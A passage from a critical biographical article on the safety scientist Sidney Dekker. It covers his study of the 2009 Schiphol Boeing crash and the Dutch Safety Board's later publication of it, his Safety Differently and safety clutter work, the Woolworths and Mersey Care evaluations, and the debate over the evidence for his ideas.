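This is a convincing argument against relying on a reminder alone. Still, watching the airspeed is among a pilot's most basic duties, and other crews had coped with the same fault. On an earlier flight of the same aircraft, a pilot responded by disconnecting the autopilot and the autothrottle. He did not report the fault, because no warning had appeared.

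### The Safety Board's conclusions

The Board published its final report in May 2010. It agreed with Dekker about the mechanism and agreed that the crew could not have known which systems were using the false height. The two reports differ mostly in their explanations of what the pilots did next.

| Question | Dekker, July 2009 | Dutch Safety Board, May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Why did nobody notice the low speed? | The checklist took the crew's attention, and nothing changed that would have drawn it back | The crew failed to monitor speed and nose attitude, although the speed display was flashing |
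| Why did they not go around? | The approach still looked manageable | They did not follow a standard rule |
| Why did the recovery fail? | The autothrottle surprised them again, and they had no specific training for a stall so near the ground | They did not carry out the procedure correctly |
| What should Boeing have done? | Removed the single point of failure | Told pilots about the problem in 2004 |

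The date in the last row refers to a warning that Boeing had added to a guide for use before departure. If a radio altimeter was out of order, crews were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. Dekker's statement that pilots could find nothing about the link in their documentation is therefore slightly too strong. But the warning applied to faults known before take-off, and Boeing never added it to the in-flight manuals.

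The Dutch Safety Board did not attribute the crash to the pilots alone. In a summary of its findings, the Board (2010) said that the short turn towards the runway had masked the autothrottle's malfunction and that international rules on stall training were inadequate. It was milder about Boeing, suggesting that the company might have looked at the problem again sooner if airlines had reported more cases.

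Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. The Board names the crew's failure to monitor the speed as a cause of the crash, while Dekker thinks the failure itself needs explaining. Both views can be right, but they lead to different remedies, and Dekker's put much more of the burden on the manufacturer.

### Publication after ten years

The Board did not publish Dekker's study with its own report. On 20 January 2020 The New York Times published an investigation by Chris Hamby, who had obtained the study. Hamby's article, also carried by the NZ Herald, reported how the Board had changed its draft report after comments from an American team. The team included Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

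Many of these comments stand in an appendix to the Board's report, so several of the changes are well documented:

- The draft called it "remarkable" that Boeing had left airlines without a software safeguard for some older aircraft. The Americans objected that "no unacceptable risk had been identified", and the Board deleted the remark.
- The draft cited research, some of it by Boeing, on how complex automation confuses pilots. The Board removed the mention of Boeing.
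- The Board added passages by the American team, some of them nearly word for word and without attribution. One described Boeing's safety programme.
- The Board kept its criticism that Boeing had not informed pilots, but softened some of the wording.

The documents do not show why the Board agreed to the changes. Jan Paternotte, a Dutch member of parliament, accused Boeing of "strong-arming outside parties". Pieter van Vollenhoven, who chaired the Board at the time, said it often came under pressure but that this did not influence its reports, according to DutchNews' *Dutch investigators 'played down' design flaws after 2009 Boeing crash*. Joris Melkert, an aviation expert at Delft University, considered it normal to let everyone involved comment on a draft. Joe Sedor, who had led the American team for the NTSB, said such changes were not unusual.

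The evidence about the unpublished study is weaker. Dekker and a second, unnamed person told Hamby that the Board had backed away from plans to publish it. The Board replied that it did not commonly publish expert studies and had made the decision alone. Dekker estimated that the final report included about one page's worth of his 129 pages. NL Times wrote that the American comments had caused the Board to leave out most of the study, but Hamby's article does not establish that.

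The Board put the study online the next day, having told the newspaper a week earlier that the study was confidential. Its new chairman, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, said that its practices had changed and that "we now publish as much as possible", according to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*. He said that changing a draft after receiving comments was standard procedure and insisted that the Board had acted independently.

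Dutch members of parliament held a hearing in February, which Boeing and the American officials declined to attend. Dijsselbloem conceded at the hearing that the Board could be more open about its sources, the NZ Herald reported. Van Vollenhoven stood by the emphasis on the crew, saying that "the pilots could have prevented it".

### How far the 737 MAX comparison holds

The investigation attracted attention because of two later crashes of the 737 MAX, the successor to the model that crashed at Schiphol. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. David Woods told Hamby that the Schiphol crash "should have woken everybody up".

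Woods was Dekker's doctoral adviser, and the two other named experts who supported Dekker's case in the article were his former students. One of them, the 737 instructor Erik van der Lely, said he had not known that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter until he read the study. An unnamed senior FAA official also praised the study and saw the similarities with the MAX.

The design similarities are strong. In all three accidents, one faulty sensor set off a powerful automatic command, although the aircraft carried two such sensors. Each time, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and handle the problem, and had left useful information out of their manual. In both cases, the remedy was new software that compared the two sensors.

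The comparison with the MAX accidents is weaker on what the pilots faced. On the MAX, a sensor measuring the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air led a computer to push the nose down after take-off. At Schiphol, the automation quietly left the thrust at idle during a descent in which idle thrust was normal at first. The Board thought that an immediate and correct response to the stall warning would have saved the aircraft. Boeing replied that the accidents involved "fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight". That is accurate but does not answer the point about relying on a single sensor.

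It is also doubtful that publishing the study in 2010 would have prevented the MAX crashes. Boeing had known since 2004 that a faulty altimeter reading could idle the engines, and from 2006 it offered software that blocked this if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. The software did not work with the autothrottle computer on some older aircraft, including the one that crashed at Schiphol. Boeing developed a compatible version only after that accident, and the FAA then made airlines install it. Publishing the study earlier would have given regulators and pilots a fuller argument against designs that depend on one sensor, but nobody can say whether they would have acted on it.

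## The Safety Science Innovation Lab in Brisbane and the work since 2012

Dekker had been in Brisbane for about eight years by 2020, when The New York Times reported on his study of flight 1951. Much of his work there was about the rules and paperwork that organisations produce in the name of safety.

Dekker's first post at Griffith University was in ethics and law. Griffith Review's contributor note, *Sidney Dekker*, and the *Sidney Dekker* page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary both list him as director of the Key Centre for Ethics, Law, Justice and Governance. The first lists a 2011 book as his latest, so it probably dates from around the time he arrived. By his own account, he founded the Safety Science Innovation Lab in 2012. He still directs it, according to his website, and also runs a graduate certificate in safety leadership that people can enter without a degree. Biographies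 from the late 2010s also list a chair in aerospace engineering at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, but the timeline on his website does not.

### Safety Differently

Dekker coined the term "Safety Differently" in 2012, according to *Professor Sidney Dekker*, a profile from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG). In a chapter from the same year, he asked whether safety is better understood as an absence of negatives or as the presence of certain capabilities (Dekker, 2012, *Global Concept*).

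A company that takes the first view tries to reduce its injury count and adds a rule when somebody gets hurt. Dekker wants companies to find out what makes the work go well on ordinary days and build on that, which makes workers a source of solutions instead of a problem to control. He also wants managers to treat safety as an ethical duty to the people doing the work, where many now treat it as a matter of showing their superiors the right documents.

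Injury counts have many faults, but a manager who gives them up needs another way to tell whether safety is improving, and "capacity" is much harder to count.

### Safety clutter

In 2018 Drew Rae, David Provan, David Weber and Dekker named the paperwork problem "safety clutter". Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* quotes the definition, which is the build-up of procedures, documents, roles and activities "performed in the name of safety" that do nothing for the safety of operational work. The notes to a podcast by Rae and Provan, GetPodcast's *What is safety clutter?*, suggest considering what any such activity contributes to safety, how confident people are in it, and whether they agree about it.

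Rae and his co-authors say clutter can arise when two activities do the same job, when a precaution that makes sense for one task spreads to tasks where it doesn't, or when somebody specifies a task in far more detail than it needs. In their talk to Australian safety inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) gave the example of a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

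Clutter accumulates because adding is easier than removing. An accident or an audit can prompt managers to add a form, but hardly anything prompts them to drop one. Clutter takes up time and makes people cynical, since those who fill in forms they think are useless learn to comply only on the surface.

The lab looked for safety clutter in the routine work of the renewal programme at Logan Water, a utility south of Brisbane. According to Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, the researchers found that safety documents had little to do with keeping the crews safe, and that removing clutter made the crews more productive.

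That finding is easiest to reach in highly repetitive work. A precaution against a rare disaster looks useless in almost every week, and a year without a disaster doesn't show whether it was clutter. Dekker's own account of drift into failure at Alaska Airlines is about this problem. Decluttering therefore needs some way to tell a useless form from a safeguard that hasn't been needed yet. Asking the people who do the work will help identify useless forms, but it will probably help less with safeguards against rare failures, such as one in the tail of an MD-80.

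### Thirty supermarkets

The lab also ran a field trial with published numbers, in Woolworths supermarkets in and around Brisbane. It began when Dekker asked a room of managers why they didn't do away with the rules and let people do their jobs, and somebody from the Woolworths safety team answered "Why not?" Oberg (2017), in *The Woolworths Project*, describes a twelve-month study of 30 stores in three groups:

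- Ten control stores changed nothing.
- Ten "local ownership" stores could drop every safety process that the law did not require.
- Ten "ownership and engagement" stores could do the same, and their leadership teams also attended three workshops on Safety Differently and took part in a change programme.

Nineteen of the twenty stores that had the choice stopped using the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of checklists, team talks and legal requirements. Some managers found they could now get real hazards fixed. One store with faulty box cutters was able to try different knives, whereas the old system had often been slow to deal with such problems. At another store, large milk deliveries caused congestion and accidents, but the company refused to split the load because the order was 30 crates below the minimum.

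Lost-time injuries, which keep somebody off work, fell significantly in the group with the workshops (p = 0.03, with a large effect size of 0.86). Oberg doesn't mention a fall or a rise in the stores that only dropped the rules. On the published evidence, dropping the rules was not enough to reduce injuries, although people often say that Woolworths threw out its safety rules and injuries went down. The reduction may have come from the workshops alone or from combining them with dropping the rules. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that kept the rules and attended workshops.

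Retellings also call the trial randomised. Oberg calls it only "controlled", and the lists of stores suggest that they were grouped by location. Annerley and Buranda, close to the city centre, are both in the second group, while Jimboomba, Greenbank and other outlying places make up most of the third. Stores in different areas can differ in staff, customers and buildings.

Oberg considers two other explanations for the result. She thinks attention from researchers is an unlikely cause, because they surveyed and observed all three groups but only one got the workshops. Staff might also have reported fewer of their accidents, although she saw no sign of it. She accepts that the trial cannot prove the cause but thinks it was probably the intervention. Woolworths paid for her doctoral scholarship, and Dekker was her principal supervisor. The result could still be right, and this is a promising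 first trial that other researchers should repeat with random assignment.

### Restorative just culture at Mersey Care

Dekker's first book on just culture was about who gets to draw the line between an honest mistake and an offence. Restorative just culture mostly sets that question aside. After an incident, the organisation asks who was hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to meet that need. In a hospital, those hurt may include the patient, the family and the nurse who made the mistake. The nurse is still accountable, but for what has to happen next, such as telling the family honestly what went wrong and helping to prevent it from happening again. The approach borrows from restorative justice in schools and youth crime.

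Its first large use was at Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust with about 8,000 staff that provides mental health and community care in the Liverpool area. In 2014 the trust had a notably high number of disciplinary cases. It first tried to make the disciplinary process better and faster, which didn't help. From 2016 it stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, replaced many investigations with conversations among everyone involved, and removed judgemental language from its policies. It also offered support sooner after serious incidents. Patient Safety Learning's *Just culture NHS Mersey Care documentary* (2018) presents the change as an "amazing transformation", and a film about the change brought it to a wider audience.

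The main published evaluation is *Restorative Just Culture* by Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, with Dekker as the last of five authors. The researchers spent nine days at the trust, interviewed senior staff, and compared records from before and after the change.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two divisions | 66 | 37 |
| Requests for face-to-face counselling, yearly average | 283 | 378 |
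| Salary costs in each of two years, corrected for inflation and acquisitions | £157m, £157m | £143m, £154m |

Reports of adverse events also rose by 7% to 18% a year. Kaur and colleagues take this as a sign of openness, assuming that the real number of incidents stayed about the same.

The number of cases fell substantially, partly as a direct result of the trust freezing suspensions. Fewer people therefore went through a process that staff experienced as punishment. The evaluation did not measure whether patients were safer.

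The economic claim is much weaker. Kaur and colleagues estimate a benefit of about £2.5 million. They add £4 million saved on salaries to £1 million saved on legal and termination costs, then credit half of the total to the new culture. They call this share "conservative" but don't base it on any data. Most of the salary saving also comes from a single year, and by the second year costs were only £3 million below their starting level. The savings they could trace to a mechanism were small, at about £110,000 from sickness absence and £50,000 from paid suspensions.

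The paper also mistakenly halves the fall of about £9 million to get a yearly figure, though this was already the fall in the yearly average. Correcting the error would make the estimate larger but no more reliable, because there is no comparison trust to show what would have happened anyway.

The evaluators had close ties to what they were evaluating. Two of the five authors worked for the trust. One of them, Amanda Oates, was its executive director of workforce, a post that also appears on the list of people interviewed. Nobody interviewed frontline staff directly, which the paper concedes would have been valuable. Dekker is listed under both Griffith and Art of Work Solutions, a Brisbane company. The paper states that the researchers had no role in putting the new culture into practice, but Dekker had developed the approach they were assessing. NHS England (2021) describes the trust as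 working with him on a study "highlighting the economic case for just culture", although the study was meant to find out whether there was one.

Later figures are more impressive but harder to assess. NHS England's *Sharing good practice* (2019) reports a 54% fall in disciplinary investigations over two years and £1.7 million saved on suspensions and cover for suspended staff. Patient Safety Learning reports an 85% fall in investigations and a 95% fall in suspensions, while the workforce grew by 135%. The trust had taken over other organisations in the meantime, so the before and after figures cover different groups of staff.

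### Later books and films

Most of Dekker's later books extend these two ideas. *The Safety Anarchist* (2017) argues for relying on workers' expertise and cutting bureaucracy, and *Compliance Capitalism* (2021) blames free markets for much of the overregulation of workers. *Do Safety Differently* (2022), with Todd Conklin, is a practical guide. In *Random Noise* (2024), Georgina Poole and Dekker argue against judging a company's safety by its injury counts. By that standard, a year of injury counts from ten supermarkets is also weak evidence for Safety Differently.

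Dekker's 2025 books include *Restorative Just Culture*, *Being a Crisis Chaplain* and *Safety Theater*, which links the desire for perfection to clutter, inauthenticity and accidents. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Breaking the Silence* recommends *Safety Theater* but leaves open whether it offers solutions. Dekker also directed and presented the documentary *Safety Differently: The Movie* (2017) and made further films on just culture and failure in complex systems.

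### The dispute over evidence

The safety consultant Dominic Cooper made the broadest attack in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020). He grouped Safety Differently with the related approaches of Safety-II, Erik Hollnagel's proposal to study how everyday work succeeds, and Human and Organisational Performance (HOP), the practice of looking for weaknesses in the system before looking at the worker. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that any of the three reduces injuries, and no new methods for doing so. He also pointed out that some of their principles, such as involving employees, have been in safety law for decades.

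A similar argument took place earlier in medicine. Dekker and Nancy Leveson had defended the systems approach, which looks for the causes of medical harm in the organisation as well as in the individual doctor. Levitt, in *Challenging the systems approach*, objected that rates of harm were not improving. Dekker replied with "The bad apple theory won't work", which Exaly's *Sidney Dekker publications by year* dates to 2014.

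The lab's members have replied mainly by demanding evidence for conventional safety practices in return. Rae distinguishes the safety of work, which depends on things like tools, surroundings and colleagues, from "safety work", such as risk assessments, inductions and audits. He told the inspectors that there is "very, very little specific evidence" linking the two. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) extends the complaint to safety research in general. In response to the charge that there are no methods, *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods, Dekker and colleagues, sets out what safety staff could do differently.

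This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that the older methods have been shown to work, but it doesn't show that the newer ones do. If nobody knows which safety activities matter, that is a reason to test each one before removing it as well as before adding it.

A more direct reply came from the meeting at Lund in June 2026, where Dekker gave a keynote on developments over the past twenty years. In the volume edited by Woltjer and Bergström, Bram Couteaux and Anthony Smoker looked for empirical studies of Safety-II and found seven, five of them conference papers. Only one reported a measured improvement in operations. In that study, Couteaux, who works for the airline Transavia, analysed 5,000 flights to see how crews achieve a stable approach, with the aircraft set up for landing in good time. The airline changed its procedures and training accordingly, and unstable approaches fell by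 37% in a year.

Couteaux and Smoker conclude that it is now difficult to maintain that Safety-II has no empirical merit, which is only just true. Couteaux was assessing his own study, and a before-and-after change at one airline could have other causes. The two journal articles, on Beijing taxis and merchant shipping, compare which factors matter under the old and new approaches, but do not test whether accidents fell. Six years after Cooper's paper, it would be fairer to say there is "very little evidence" than "none", and that evidence concerns Hollnagel's version more than Dekker's.

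### Did Dekker get the Swiss cheese model wrong?

Critics also complain that Dekker and his allies make older safety thinking look cruder than it was. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, writes that what Hollnagel calls "Safety-I" has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She is criticizing Hollnagel there, not Dekker, but Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, accuses both Dekker and Leveson of misrepresenting James Reason.

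In his 2004 paper on drift, Dekker had already criticised models of the same kind as James Reason's Swiss cheese model, with its holes in layers of defence. In *Safety Differently*, he treats Reason's model as a product of the worldview of Descartes and Newton. He reads Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, as the source of a belief that big accidents must have big causes. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, replies that the law does not imply this. When somebody fires a gun, the trigger pushes back on the finger with equal force, but this has no bearing on how much damage the bullet does.

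Dekker also connects Reason's model with Descartes's separation of mind and matter, which supposedly leaves human error as a final explanation once investigators have ruled out mechanical failure. But Hopkins is clearly right that investigators who use the model look for the causes of the error, such as a badly lit dial or a decision by management. Dekker's mistake is odd, because he and his colleagues had credited Reason as one of the sources of the new view of human error.

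Hopkins is less convincing on hindsight. He argues that it biases people who want to allocate blame but helps those who want to prevent the next accident. Yet even an investigator with no interest in blame can overrate a warning sign because the outcome is known, and may then recommend the wrong remedy. Dekker's older objection, that Reason's model doesn't explain how the holes develop, also holds up better than the philosophical argument. Reason's fuller diagram traces the holes back to the organisation, but still shows only what was wrong by the time of the accident.

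Some of Dekker's colleagues are more conciliatory. Provan told the inspectors that the traditional frameworks are necessary but incomplete. Rae said, with Dekker listening, that he was "not remotely a fan" of the name Safety Differently, because it tells people who have spent their careers on safety that they have been doing it wrong. Dekker himself wrote a warm tribute, *Pure Reason*, after Reason's death. In it, he recalls Reason telling him that his method of reconstructing what people were thinking amounted to "trying to crawl into the skull of a dead man".

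### Why the older ideas spread better

In his paper at Lund, Carsten Busch examines why the new view has not displaced its rivals. He treats safety ideas as memes, units of culture that spread by copying. His example of a successful meme is the accident triangle, which shows a few serious injuries above many minor ones and near misses. It has survived for almost a century because it is simple and visual, and people can adapt it to whatever they are promoting. "Root cause" and "human error" have similar advantages over "drift" and "adaptation".

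Busch makes an exception for HOP, which has spread through short lists and catchy phrases, and he worries that this kind of success dilutes an idea. The argument is plausible, but it is an analogy with one worked example. It also fits poorly with Cooper's complaint that these ideas had already reached regulators in four countries without evidence. And Busch's approach cannot distinguish an idea that loses out because it is hard to remember from one that loses out because managers try it and see no benefit.

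At the same meeting, Hans Nagtegaal applied the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's work to artificial intelligence, arguing for small-scale trial and error over precautionary regulation. He cited Dekker only in support, as a later writer whose view of human error fits Wildavsky's idea of safety as a continuing process.

### Honours

These come from the list on Sidney Dekker's website:

- 2002: Bronze Medal for best paper, Royal Institute of Navigation
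- 2003: Citation of Excellence, Emerald Management Reviews
- 2006: Hodgson Prize for best paper, Royal Aeronautical Society
- 2008: nomination as Eminent Scientist of the Year, International Research Promotion Council, India
- 2012: honorary member of an Italian association for non-technical skills
- 2016: Vice Chancellor's Senior Researcher Award, Griffith University, worth $3,000
- 2019: nomination for a Griffith award for research engagement

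The Oklahoma State University Foundation also offered students a critical thinking award in his name for some years from 2005. According to the website, testimony to a US Senate committee on 8 July 2014 drew on *Drift into Failure*. The website also mistakenly gives that date for the Hudson River landing, so the testimony date may be a copying error.

The grandest claim about Dekker is that in 2023 Stanford University ranked him in the top 1% of the most influential scientists "since Isaac Newton". This almost certainly refers to a list that John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, compiles with colleagues from Scopus, a database of academic publications. The list combines six measures of how often other researchers cite an author, with adjustments for co-authorship, and its career-long version counts citations only from 1996 onwards. A high place shows that researchers cite Dekker often compared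 with other authors in the database, but it doesn't measure influence since Newton's time. The list also counts critical and favourable citations alike, so Cooper's attack can raise Dekker's score as much as a favourable paper would.
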